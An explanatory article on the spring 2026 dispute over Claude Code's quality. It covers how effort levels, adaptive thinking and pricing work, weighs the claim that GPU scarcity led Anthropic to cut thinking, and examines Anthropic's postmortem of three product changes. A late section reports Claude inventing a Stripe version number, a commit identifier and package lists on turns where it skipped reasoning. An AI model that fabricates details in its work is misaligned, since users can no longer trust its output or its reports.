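# Compute scarcity and reduced reasoning effort in the 2026 Claude Code quality dispute

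## How Claude Code decides how long to think

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code, the programming tool of the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Some found it less intelligent, others forgetful and repetitive. In April, the IBTimes UK article *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* reported the accusation that the company had reduced how much its models think, and linked this to a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* instead traced the complaints to three changes in the product and denied that the company ever intentionally degrades its models. Both accounts depend on how Claude Code sets the length of a model's thinking and on how much computing power that thinking uses.

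### The model, the servers and the harness

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that carries out plain-language instructions on the user's own machine. It reads a project's files, edits code and runs commands such as a test suite. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which can take dozens of steps for one task. Claude, a language model, chooses each step. In early spring 2026 the model was usually Opus 4.6, the stronger reasoner, or Sonnet 4.6, the everyday model. Newer models have since replaced both.

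The model is a set of weights, billions of numbers fixed during training. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that these weights are read-only by the time anyone sends a request, so a prompt can't change them. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token (a unit of text, often part of a word) in its vocabulary and picks one of the most probable. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

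This arithmetic, called inference, runs on servers with GPUs and similar chips. Programs reach the servers through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns what the model wrote. A request contains text and settings, one of which affects how long the model thinks.

Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness writes the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), supplies the tools, manages the conversation history and fills in any setting the user hasn't chosen. Sebastian Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many real applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model.

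A programmer who gets worse code back cannot tell from the code whether Anthropic changed the model's weights, how its servers handle requests, or what the harness sends to the model. The three changes Anthropic admitted to all affected what the harness sends, and it said that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. Load-based rationing, the alleged practice of giving each request less thinking when the servers are busy, would have happened on the servers, where users could not see it.

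### What thinking is and what it costs

Before it answers or acts, Claude can work through the problem in text it writes for itself. Thinking tokens are the tokens of that text, and the model generates them one at a time, like everything else it writes. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so when the model starts on the code, it can draw on its earlier reasoning much as it would on a file it has read. Thinking first lets the model spread the work on a hard bug over thousands of extra passes through its weights, whereas answering at once leaves it very little computation to get the fix right.

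Anthropic's April update states that longer thinking generally produces better output. But *Claude Opus 4.6*, the launch announcement, warned that the model's deeper thinking could add cost and delay on simple tasks, and advised users who saw it overthinking to turn its thinking down a level. Less thinking therefore doesn't always reduce quality. It may make no difference when renaming a variable, but it probably hurts when fixing a bug that spans several files.

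Thinking counts as output, and Anthropic charges roughly five times as much for output as for input because output takes much more chip time per token. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* divides the handling of a request into two phases. The model reads the whole input during prefill, then writes its output during decode, one token per run, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs in sequence. At launch, Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

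A request to Opus 4.6 might include 30,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 1,000 tokens of new material, and produce a 300-token reply. The server has already processed the earlier conversation and stored the result in a prompt cache, so those tokens are billed at a tenth of the input price. The three parts cost 1.5, 0.5 and 0.75 cents, or 2.75 cents in total, excluding the surcharge for storing new text in the cache. If the model thinks for 3,000 tokens before it replies, that adds 7.5 cents and nearly quadruples the bill. The model also has to run 3,000 more times, which makes the user wait longer and leaves the chip less time for other work.

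Thinking uses computing capacity, so a company short of capacity could free some by having its models think less. This is the physical basis of the rationing charge, but it does not show whether Anthropic did so.

### From a prompt to an edit

Anthropic's guide to sessions follows one small job through the system. A user asks Claude Code to fix the failing test in a named file. Claude Code builds a request from the tool definitions, the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message. It adds a value for effort, the setting for how much work Claude should put in, and sends the request to the API.

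Software on the server splits the text into tokens and turns each into a number. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the server also writes the effort value into the prompt, so the model processes it as part of the input. The model learned during training how to behave at each effort level. No separate mechanism on the server counts thinking tokens and stops the model when it reaches a limit.

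The test file is not in the conversation yet, so the model thinks briefly and returns a structured instruction to read it. Claude Code reads the file, appends it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. The model's second reply is an instruction to read the code under test. Once both files are in the conversation, the model returns an edit, which Claude Code applies to the file on the user's disk. The fourth reply is a command to run the tests. They pass, and the fifth reply is a short summary.

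That makes five requests for one small fix, each containing the entire conversation so far. The model can think before any reply, but it usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after a new instruction. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the history so the model can see on later steps why it made an edit. One of the three faults that Anthropic admitted in April broke this feature.

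### Effort levels

Opus 4.6 came with four effort levels: low, medium, high (the default) and max. Anthropic added a fifth, xhigh, for Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic's current documentation describes how the levels affect thinking as follows.

| Level | Effect on thinking |
|---|---|
| low | As little as possible; none on simple tasks |
| medium | Moderate; may skip simple queries |
| high | On most requests that benefit, and deep on complex ones |
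| xhigh | More often and deeper than at high |
| max | Most often and deepest, with no constraint on length |

The effort setting affects more than how much Claude thinks. At higher levels, Claude also reads more files, runs more checks and does more of a task before returning to the user. At lower levels, it tends to ask the user for context instead of using tokens to find it. In an Anthropic diagram of one example prompt, the high-effort path uses roughly seven times as many tokens as the low-effort path, but this figure is illustrative, not measured. Skipped files and untested edits may therefore result from low effort even if Claude's thinking on each step has hardly changed.

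Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that the company calibrates the effort scale for each model, so medium on one model may not equal medium on another. A level can also correspond to a number. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, gave the medium setting on Opus 4.6 as 85. Effort is soft guidance, so no level guarantees a set amount of thinking. The only hard limit is a cap on a request's total output, and a model that reaches it is cut off mid-sentence.

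By April, users could override the default effort level by typing a command or editing a settings file, or get high effort for a single turn by putting the word "ultrathink" in a prompt. After Anthropic lowered the default to medium in March, it added notices and a selector to point out the choice, but by its own account most users kept the medium default.

### Adaptive thinking and fixed budgets

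Opus 4.6 also changed how the length of thinking is set. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* explains that developers who wanted extended thinking from earlier Opus models had to set a fixed token budget for it. With adaptive thinking, the model instead decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and the effort level makes it more or less likely to think. A simple question may get an answer with no thinking, while a tricky bug triggers a long stretch of it.

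Cherny wrote that letting the model decide how long to think "tends to work better than fixed thinking budgets across the board", but gave no measurements. The claim is reasonable, because a fixed budget suits jobs of similar difficulty, and an agent's steps range from working out why a test fails, which is hard, to reading the output of a passing test, which is trivial. But the model can mistake a hard step for an easy one and skip the thinking, and the user has no set budget to check it against. On Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, users who distrusted the new mode could return to a fixed budget by setting an environment variable, a value that a program reads when it starts. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* confirms that Opus 4.7 removed that option.

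Adaptive thinking makes any later drop in thinking harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's documentation, requests that only process a tool's result can go without thinking even at the top effort levels, and thinking per request tends to fall as a conversation grows longer. If a user's average falls from one month to the next, the cause may be a lower effort setting, but longer sessions and a different mix of tasks have to be ruled out first.

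### Two ways to pay

Companies and individual developers can pay Anthropic by the token through the API, at the prices given above. In 2025, when an earlier Sonnet was current, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* reported that Claude Code cost an average of $6 per developer per day, and less than $12 a day for 90% of users. Anthropic charges for all the thinking tokens the model generates, including those Claude Code hides from the user.

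The alternative is a subscription, such as the Pro or Max plan, with a flat fee and usage limits. Subscribers don't pay per token, but each request counts toward their limits. Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code*, an analysis by a web agency, mentions a quota measured over five hours. Subscribers reach that limit sooner when the model thinks longer.

Anthropic's financial incentives around thinking depend on how the user pays. API customers pay more when Claude thinks more, while subscribers pay the same fee and Anthropic pays for the extra computing until they reach their usage limit. The release note announcing the lower default on Opus 4.6, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, listed Max and Team subscribers as the affected users.

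### Main dates in 2026

- **February:** Anthropic releases Opus 4.6; Cherny dates the switch to adaptive thinking by default to 9 February.
- **3 or 4 March:** Anthropic lowers the default effort from high to medium (Cherny gives the earlier date, Anthropic's April update the later).
- **5 to 12 March:** Thinking redaction reaches users, and Claude Code stops showing or storing the text of Claude's thinking by default.
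- **2 April:** Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, files an analysis of 6,852 session logs, as VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports.
- **7 April:** The default returns to high for API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise users, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026); Pro and Max subscribers follow on 22 April, by the date in ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026).
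- **About 12 April:** IBTimes UK publishes its report, which includes posts of that date and so cannot be earlier.
- **23 April:** Anthropic publishes its postmortem, the account of the three changes, and resets usage limits for all subscribers.

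## The claim that scarce GPUs led Anthropic to cut Claude's thinking

IBTimes UK reported a belief that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's performance to keep its systems stable under heavy load. The headline cites "experts" as saying that AI demand is straining GPU supply, but the article quotes only one person about Claude's thinking.

### The sources behind the article

That person is Teng Yan, who writes about cryptocurrency and AI. The article reproduces two of his X posts, both from 12 April 2026, and presents them as threads in which many users shared the same worry. In one, Yan wrote that Anthropic had "sneakily turned down how hard claude thinks before editing code", lowered the default effort from high to medium and hidden the reasoning from session logs, all without telling users. He offered no measurements of his own, but cited as proof an AMD director's records of about 7,000 sessions,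 the ones Laurenzo analysed.

In the other post, Yan wrote that computing capacity was very tight and that a fast-growing user base on fixed infrastructure left less for each session, so Anthropic would "have to ration somewhere". He said he did not blame the company. He was inferring what a company in Anthropic's position would have to do, and did not claim to know what Anthropic had decided.

In his biography on Reletter's *Teng's Thoughts*, Yan calls himself an ex-doctor turned researcher. The podcast Liquid Culture, which interviewed him about compute markets, among other subjects, adds that he came to crypto from health-tech startups. He founded Chain of Thought, which Brody and Paddy describe in *Announcing Our Sale* as an independent research publication on crypto and AI for investors and builders. They also praise his research, but they had just sold him their newsletter, so their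 praise is weak evidence of its quality. Yan may well know the GPU market, but nothing in these profiles suggests that he had access to Anthropic's plans or servers.

Yan's evidence of scarcity was "our CRS index", which he said showed GPUs in "scarcity territory". Readers cannot check this claim because his post did not explain what CRS stands for, what the index measures or where scarcity begins on its scale, and IBTimes UK printed the claim without asking him to explain it.

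If Yan's index resembles those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, it measures the market price of renting GPUs and doesn't show how busy Anthropic's servers are. According to the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, its indexes track the hourly rental price of Nvidia's H100, A100 and B200 chips. The firm collects prices from large cloud companies, smaller GPU clouds and marketplaces, adds surveys of contract prices, and takes a weighted mean. A rise means that renting a chip has become more expensive across the market, but a company that signed its contracts early can still have spare chips.

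IBTimes UK had no source inside Anthropic, no internal document and no company comment about why Claude's thinking might have been cut. The article's passage on hardware refers to experts without naming any. The article cites The Guardian, Bloomberg and IBM only on Claude Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic had announced that month and withheld from general release. Four of the article's six headed parts deal mainly with Mythos and the security risks it raises.

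Better-sourced outlets reported the same suspicion within days. Fortune's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing resources, and allegations, some from competitors, that it was deliberately degrading performance for that reason. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* covered similar speculation on X, GitHub and Reddit. Both outlets included Anthropic's denial, and neither had direct evidence of motive.

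### The argument in full

Yan's post on rationing contains the outline of a serious argument. With the missing steps filled in, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Demand for Claude outran Anthropic's capacity.** Partly documented. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* counts demand for Claude Code among the causes of a run on GPUs. The shortage at Anthropic itself is an inference, drawn mainly from outages and from stricter usage limits at peak hours.
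2. **Thinking uses capacity.** Documented, since thinking is output like any other.
3. **Less thinking frees capacity without a visible price rise or outage.** Partly documented. The saving follows from how inference works, but the idea that Anthropic valued a less visible way of saving is an inference.
4. **Anthropic lowered Claude's thinking.** Documented for the March change to the default effort level. Any cut beyond that is in dispute.
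5. **Scarcity is therefore the likely cause.** Inferred.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. The premises would show that Anthropic had a motive and a means, but the conclusion holds only if scarcity explains the change better than the alternatives do. Cherny, who leads Claude Code, offered one alternative when he said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens per task. A lower default saves tokens for subscribers close to their usage limits, and it also saves computing capacity for Anthropic. Anthropic might have made the same change for either reason, so the change alone doesn't show which one it was.

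The complaints about quality are even weaker evidence. The essay *The Claude Code Nerf* counts four earlier waves of complaints in the preceding eight months and says each ended with Anthropic acknowledging an infrastructure bug. Axios mentions another possibility, that people may get used to a tool that once amazed them and begin to notice its faults. This habituation cannot explain a change in a default setting, but it could lead more people to blame that setting for every bad answer.

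A company short of GPUs has options other than cutting its model's thinking. *Is a compute crunch coming*, an industry-wide forecast by the research group Epoch AI, predicts that scarce compute will raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. It also says companies may put more work into serving models efficiently. Anthropic had already rationed use openly through peak-hour limits. Supporters of the scarcity claim can reply that these limits show a company under pressure, and that such a company would probably use several measures at once. The limits had also drawn complaints, which would make a less noticeable measure more attractive. This reply is reasonable, but it only supports the claim that Anthropic had a motive, which was already the stronger part of the argument.

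### How much capacity less thinking could free

Cutting thinking could save enough computing capacity to make the motive credible. In an illustrative case, with figures that do not come from Anthropic, a group of servers can generate 10 million tokens an hour, and an average request uses 2,000 tokens for thinking and 500 for the answer. The servers can handle 10,000,000 ÷ 2,500 = 4,000 requests an hour. If average thinking falls to 600 tokens, each request uses 1,100 tokens and the same servers can handle about 9,090 requests an hour.

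Without the cut, serving 9,090 requests an hour would take about 2.3 times as many chips. If the company could not get the extra chips, it would have to turn away more than half of the requests. A company can change a default setting in a software update much faster than it can build new data centres.

The real saving would probably be smaller. The calculation leaves out the work of reading the input, which doesn't shrink when the model thinks less on a given request. It also includes a long stretch of thinking on every request, although Claude usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after a new instruction. Suppose a small job takes five requests, with 500 tokens of output on each and 2,000 tokens of thinking on the first only. Cutting the thinking to 600 tokens reduces the total from 4,500 tokens to 3,100, so the servers can complete about 45 percent more jobs, compared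 with 127 percent more requests in the simpler case.

If less thinking produces a bad fix, the user asks again, and the servers use more capacity to process the longer conversation. In the simpler case, the savings disappear once users need about 2.3 requests to get what one request used to give them. Cutting thinking therefore saves the most on easy work, where the model didn't need the extra tokens, and may save nothing on hard engineering tasks.

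### Three versions of the claim

People who said that Anthropic had cut Claude's thinking for lack of chips often meant different things. Some meant that the company lowered the default effort partly to save compute. Others meant load-based rationing. A third group suspected that Anthropic had moved compute from Claude's users to Mythos. These versions make different predictions:

| Version | When thinking would fall | Who would be affected | What would restore it |
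|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default to save compute | Once, in early March, and equally at all hours | Users who kept the default | Choosing a higher effort level, or a return to the old default |
| Load-based rationing | At busy hours, again and again | Potentially users at every effort level | Quieter hours or more servers |
| Compute moved to Mythos | During heavy work on Mythos, even if user demand stayed flat | Depends on how Anthropic made the cut | An end to that work, or more servers |

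One version of the claim concerns Claude Code's lower default effort level. Anthropic admits that change, so only its motive is in doubt. Nolan describes it as a way to save tokens, then reports the speculation about a compute shortage. Axios reports that some users suspected Anthropic of trying to control costs. But the lower default can't explain every complaint, because it should not affect someone who had already overridden it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote on X that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated its mistakes even though he had set effort to max.

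Wanting to control costs is also different from running short of chips. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that flat subscriptions cannot pay for full thinking, so companies will quietly lower the defaults. Its main example is Laurenzo's estimate that her March usage would have cost $42,121 at the on-demand prices of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. The subscription cost $400. The gap overstates Anthropic's loss, because Bedrock's prices are what customers pay, not what the computing costs. Laurenzo was also an unusually heavy user.

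Even with plenty of chips, Anthropic could want to lose less money on its heaviest subscribers, but that would give it no reason to lower the default reasoning effort for API customers, who pay for each thinking token. A chip shortage would give it some reason to reduce thinking for all customers, especially those who pay least per token. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026), from the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, summarises a related argument by the technology analyst Ben Thompson that when compute is scarce, serving one customer means not serving another. On this view, a subscriber's long thinking costs Anthropic whatever another customer would have paid for the same chip time, so even the people making the decision would find it hard to separate cost from scarcity.

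**Load-based rationing.** Yan's remark about "less per session" and IBTimes UK's suggestion that Anthropic adjusted performance to keep its systems running under load both come close to the claim that Claude thinks less at busy hours. This charge is more serious than the one about the default because users can see and change a default, but no setting fixes the problem for a user who already selects high effort and still gets less thinking.

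Such a scheme would be simple to build, because the server already writes the effort value into the prompt and at busy times could write a lower value than the user chose. Neither Yan nor IBTimes UK offers evidence that Anthropic's servers did this. Papailiopoulos's complaint is consistent with this, but equally consistent with a software fault. Testing the claim would require records of how long Claude thought on similar work at different hours, from before and after the default changed. Yan cited one large set of logs, Laurenzo's, but only to show that Claude had become worse.

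Axios reports a suspicion that Anthropic scaled Claude back to free scarce compute for Mythos and other advanced work. The idea has some basis, since training and testing a new model uses chips that could otherwise serve existing customers. Nolan describes Mythos as larger than Opus and more expensive to run. The announcement of Mythos came too late to explain complaints that began in March, so the suspicion could be right only if Anthropic's earlier work on the model was already using the compute. To test this, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic divided its chips from week to week.

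Nolan also reports a different suspicion about Mythos, that Anthropic held it back from the public because it lacked the capacity to serve it. Anthropic cited security concerns. If the suspicion is right, it is evidence of a shortage, but it would suggest that Anthropic limited access to Mythos because existing customers were already using the chips, not that Mythos took capacity away from Claude's users.

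Moving chips to Mythos would not by itself make Claude think less. With fewer servers, requests might wait longer or fail instead. Anthropic would still have had to lower the default, ration thinking by load or find some other way to shorten it. All three versions could therefore be true at once, but evidence for one does not establish the others. Yan's posts switch between versions without saying so. He reports that the default was lowered, but explains it as rationing per session.

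## Anthropic's account: three product changes and no intended degradation

Anthropic gave its first detailed answer on 6 April, four days after Laurenzo filed her analysis and 17 days before the postmortem. Cherny, posting as bcherny, thanked her for the work but disputed its main conclusion. She had estimated that Claude's thinking was about 67 percent shallower by late February. Cherny named two changes that would have affected thinking depth, the switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February and the lower default effort on 3 March. He also suspected that her analysis had mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking, because Claude Code no longer stored the thinking text.

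Cherny described both as February changes, but the default was lowered on 3 March, so it cannot have shortened Claude's thinking in late February. If Laurenzo's estimate was right, only adaptive thinking, of Cherny's two causes, came early enough. Anthropic later left adaptive thinking out of its postmortem.

Cherny defended medium effort as "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users, and wrote that ideally Claude Code would have used it from the start. He also promised to test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers, who got it the next day.

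### The denials

When users on X claimed that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code, Cherny replied "This is false", according to VentureBeat. On 11 April his colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that Anthropic degrades its models to better serve demand, and said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. Yet just the day before, Anthropic had shipped the fix for a bug that made Claude forget its own reasoning. VentureBeat mostly paraphrases Shihipar's post, so he may have meant only the claims of a secret downgrade.

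Anthropic told Axios that it had adjusted the default level of reasoning, but denied that the change had anything to do with compute constraints or Mythos. It also referred Axios to Cherny's 6 March post on X. In the part Axios quotes, Cherny explains how to change the effort setting but gives no reason for the new default. Nolan asked the company specific questions for Fortune's 14 April article, but it declined to answer them on the record.

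Unlike Yan, the people who made these denials were in a position to know. But they also had an interest in the answer, and none of them published data that an outsider could check.

### The postmortem

On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. All three affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building other agents on the same software) and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for general office work).

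| Change | Start | End, according to Anthropic | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old thinking cleared after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic argues that the changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. In March, a programmer who kept the default effort setting and worked in short sessions would have noticed only the first change, while someone who always chose maximum effort but left sessions open overnight would have noticed only the second.

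Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft manager who had set effort to max, may have been in the second group. His complaint, in Nolan's article of 14 April, covered two weeks, and the bug was active for much of that time. The bug described in the postmortem could therefore explain his complaint, which the lower default could not. It is unknown whether he had left sessions idle.

Anthropic also wrote that it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. That statement is directly relevant to whether Anthropic rationed compute based on load, but the company did not describe how it checked or publish any measurements.

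### The lower default was a decision

Anthropic said it lowered the default effort level partly because some users of Opus 4.6 found that, at high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It also cited internal tests in which medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. Medium effort, it said, also avoided the very long waits and made users' limits last longer.

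Anthropic now calls the lower default reasoning effort "the wrong tradeoff". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, groups it with the other two changes as an engineering misstep. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that Anthropic's internal evaluations caught none of the three issues. This is wrong about the default, because the evaluations detected the loss of intelligence and Anthropic decided to accept it. The software worked as intended, but the company misjudged how much the loss would matter to users.

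The end date for the lower default is also incomplete. Pro and Max subscribers kept medium effort on the 4.6 models until 22 April, although Anthropic said it had resolved all three issues by 20 April. For them the lower default lasted seven weeks instead of five.

### How Claude lost its earlier reasoning

The second change was meant to reduce the computation needed to resume old sessions. After an hour of inactivity, the prompt cache no longer holds the conversation, so the server has to process all of it again.

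The user 6keZbCECT2uB objected that he often left sessions for hours or days and expected to resume them with their full context. Cherny replied that, in an extreme case, a user who returned to a 900,000-token session after an hour would send all those tokens through the model again with a single message. That would use up a significant part of the user's limit, especially on the Pro plan. The team had tried warning users on social media and showing a tip inside the product. It then tried removing old tool results, old messages or old thinking after a break. Cherny wrote that removing thinking "performed the best", but he gave no results.

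Claude Code was meant to clear the older thinking once, when the user returned, and then resume sending the full reasoning history. In the version Anthropic shipped, the instruction to clear stayed on until the program closed, so with every later request the API kept only the latest block of reasoning and discarded the rest.

An invented session shows the difference. A programmer asks Claude to speed up a slow web page. On the first turn, Claude finds that a database query is causing the delay (reasoning A). On the second, it concludes that it must not alter the database table, because a billing program also reads it (reasoning B). The programmer leaves for 90 minutes, then returns and gives three more instructions. Claude reasons about each one (C, D and E). The table below lists the earlier reasoning that Claude can see at the start of each of these three turns.

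| Turn | Intended design | Faulty design |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the first after the break | B | B |
| 4 | B, C | C |
| 5 | B, C, D | D |

The middle column assumes that A stays out once Claude Code has removed it, which Anthropic's description leaves open. By turn 5 under the faulty design, Claude can still read its edits and visible replies, but not its reason for leaving the table alone. It might propose altering the table or investigate the query again. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition. The fault was worse if the programmer typed a message while Claude was using a tool, because the message started a new turn and Claude lost even its reasoning about the current task.

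Even the intended design would have discarded some reasoning. Anthropic says the change was meant to make idle sessions resume faster and to lower token costs for users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and used latency as "a convenient excuse". The change would have served all of these purposes, since processing less text also means less work for Anthropic's servers.

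### Why usage limits drained faster

A prompt cache can reuse stored work only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one, because the result for each token depends on all the tokens before it. In the example, the request on turn 4 leaves out B, which was in the request on turn 3, so the server must process everything after the gap again. If 60,000 tokens of files and replies follow the gap, that text costs 30 cents at Opus 4.6's API prices instead of 3 cents, before the surcharge for storing it. When Claude Code removes C on turn 5, the server has to repeat the work from that point.

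Subscribers aren't billed for the extra processing these cache misses cause, but it counts toward their limits. Anthropic wrote that it believes the misses led to the reports that limits were draining too fast.

The bug is unlikely to be the only cause. On 26 March, the day it shipped, Anthropic also began to count peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' five-hour limits. VentureBeat describes another dispute, over a 6 March change that reduced how long Claude Code kept some cached text from an hour to five minutes. Jarred Sumner, replying for Anthropic, confirmed that the change was deliberate but denied that it made Claude Code more expensive overall. On 12 April, Cherny responded to *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) and listed ordinary cache misses in long, stale sessions among the main causes. Any of these could have affected a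 subscriber who ran out of quota in early April.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bug

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff looking for it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

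This explanation is detailed and plausible, but it is incomplete. In February, the developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Shihipar as saying that the Claude Code team runs alerts on the share of requests that hit the cache and declares an incident if that share falls too low. Anthropic does not mention in the postmortem whether the bug set off these alerts. Perhaps stale sessions made up too little of the traffic to move the average.

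Anthropic called sessions left for an hour or more a corner case, but Willison counted 11 of his own and estimated that he did more prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Engineers who work this way on long projects probably met the bug often, and they are also the most likely to notice when Claude loses the reasoning behind an edit.

### The 25-word limit

The third change came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic found the new model wordy and added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The same instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

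Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality because they covered too little. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic does not explain why limiting visible text would make code worse. One likely reason is that this text, like thinking, becomes part of the input for the next step. A model limited to 25 words of visible text after reading a file has less room to note what it found or check a result against its plan.

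The 3 percent figure is the postmortem's only measurement of lost quality, and it covers the shortest-lived of the three changes. Anthropic published no such figure for the lower default or the lost reasoning, and no estimate of how many users each change affected. According to Nolan's later Fortune article, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality. The team tracked defects, security issues and completed tasks in its own work, so its figure is not comparable with Anthropic's. But a change that lasted four days and lowered results on one test by 3 percent cannot explain much of a decline that users had been reporting since March.

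InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak because the script's reminders to guard against five kinds of mistake might have improved Claude's results under any system prompt.

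Anthropic promised to evaluate every future change to the system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version of Claude Code. By July the team had put some of this into practice. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Shihipar said that the system prompt now had an owner who had to approve changes, and that different models had different prompts. His colleague Cat Wu said the team still did not have "complete confidence" that a given change to the prompt improved the results.

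### How the denial changed

Anthropic had faced similar complaints in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the faults the company found that time, all on its servers. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic denied deliberate degradation then too, first in its incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) and then in a postmortem that InfoQ quotes.

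| Date | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2025, incident notice | "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors" |
| September 2025, postmortem | "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" |
| 23 April 2026, postmortem | "We never intentionally degrade our models" |

The sentence from the September 2025 postmortem is the most specific of the three. It explicitly denies load-based rationing, and because it doesn't include the word "intentionally", the denial would also cover an automatic system that cut quality at busy times without anyone deciding to each time. The April sentence mentions neither demand nor server load.

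There is little evidence that this was a retreat. Taken literally, a promise never to degrade the models on purpose covers every motive, including a shortage of chips. Twelve days earlier, Shihipar had denied degrading models to serve demand. Anthropic also had more reason to address server load directly in 2025, when the faults were on the servers, than in 2026, when it had traced the problem to the harness.

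The change from "model quality" to "our models" matters more. Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, after its own tests had shown that this would make Claude slightly less intelligent. The April denial is consistent with that decision only if "our models" means the weights and not the settings that Claude Code sends with a request, or if "degrade" excludes a loss of quality that Anthropic thought worthwhile for users. Anthropic did not specify which it meant. On either reading, the denial could be true even if the company's deliberate choice gave users worse answers.

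### High effort and no reasoning

After the postmortem, Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. But it maintained that the problems with Claude Code had specific technical causes, which it had "documented in full in our postmortem". Cherny had described another fault on Hacker News more than two weeks earlier, and the postmortem does not include it.

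About five hours after his first reply to Laurenzo's report, Cherny answered a user who had sent in records of five sessions. He had read all five and confirmed that every request had asked for high effort, so the lower default could not have caused the errors. In these sessions Claude had invented a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of a code revision's identifier and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented these details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny attributed the errors to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and said his team was investigating with the people responsible for the model.

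Adaptive thinking lets Claude skip reasoning on some turns, but details such as version numbers can look easy even when Claude needs to check a source. Cherny's finding suggests that the model misjudged these turns and guessed. The finding rests on five sessions from one user, which is too few to show how common the problem was.

Cherny suggested going back to a fixed thinking budget as a temporary remedy. One user wrote that it made a huge difference, but another, JamesSwift, tried it and soon sent in several more bad sessions. If the setting worked as intended, adaptive thinking cannot have been the whole problem. The reasoning bug was still active and might have caused some of his failures if he was working in old sessions.

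Anthropic may have left the fault out of the postmortem because adaptive thinking had been in place since the launch of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was investigating why Claude had become worse. The fault may also have been too rare to matter, or Anthropic may not yet have understood it. None of these reasons fits well with the claim of full documentation. The omission also matters for the timeline, because the earliest change in the postmortem is from 4 March, while Laurenzo's estimate puts most of the decline in February.

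In an earlier notice, on 9 September 2025, Anthropic listed two bugs as causes and said it was still investigating. Its postmortem eight days later listed three. In April 2026, by contrast, it presented its list of causes as complete.

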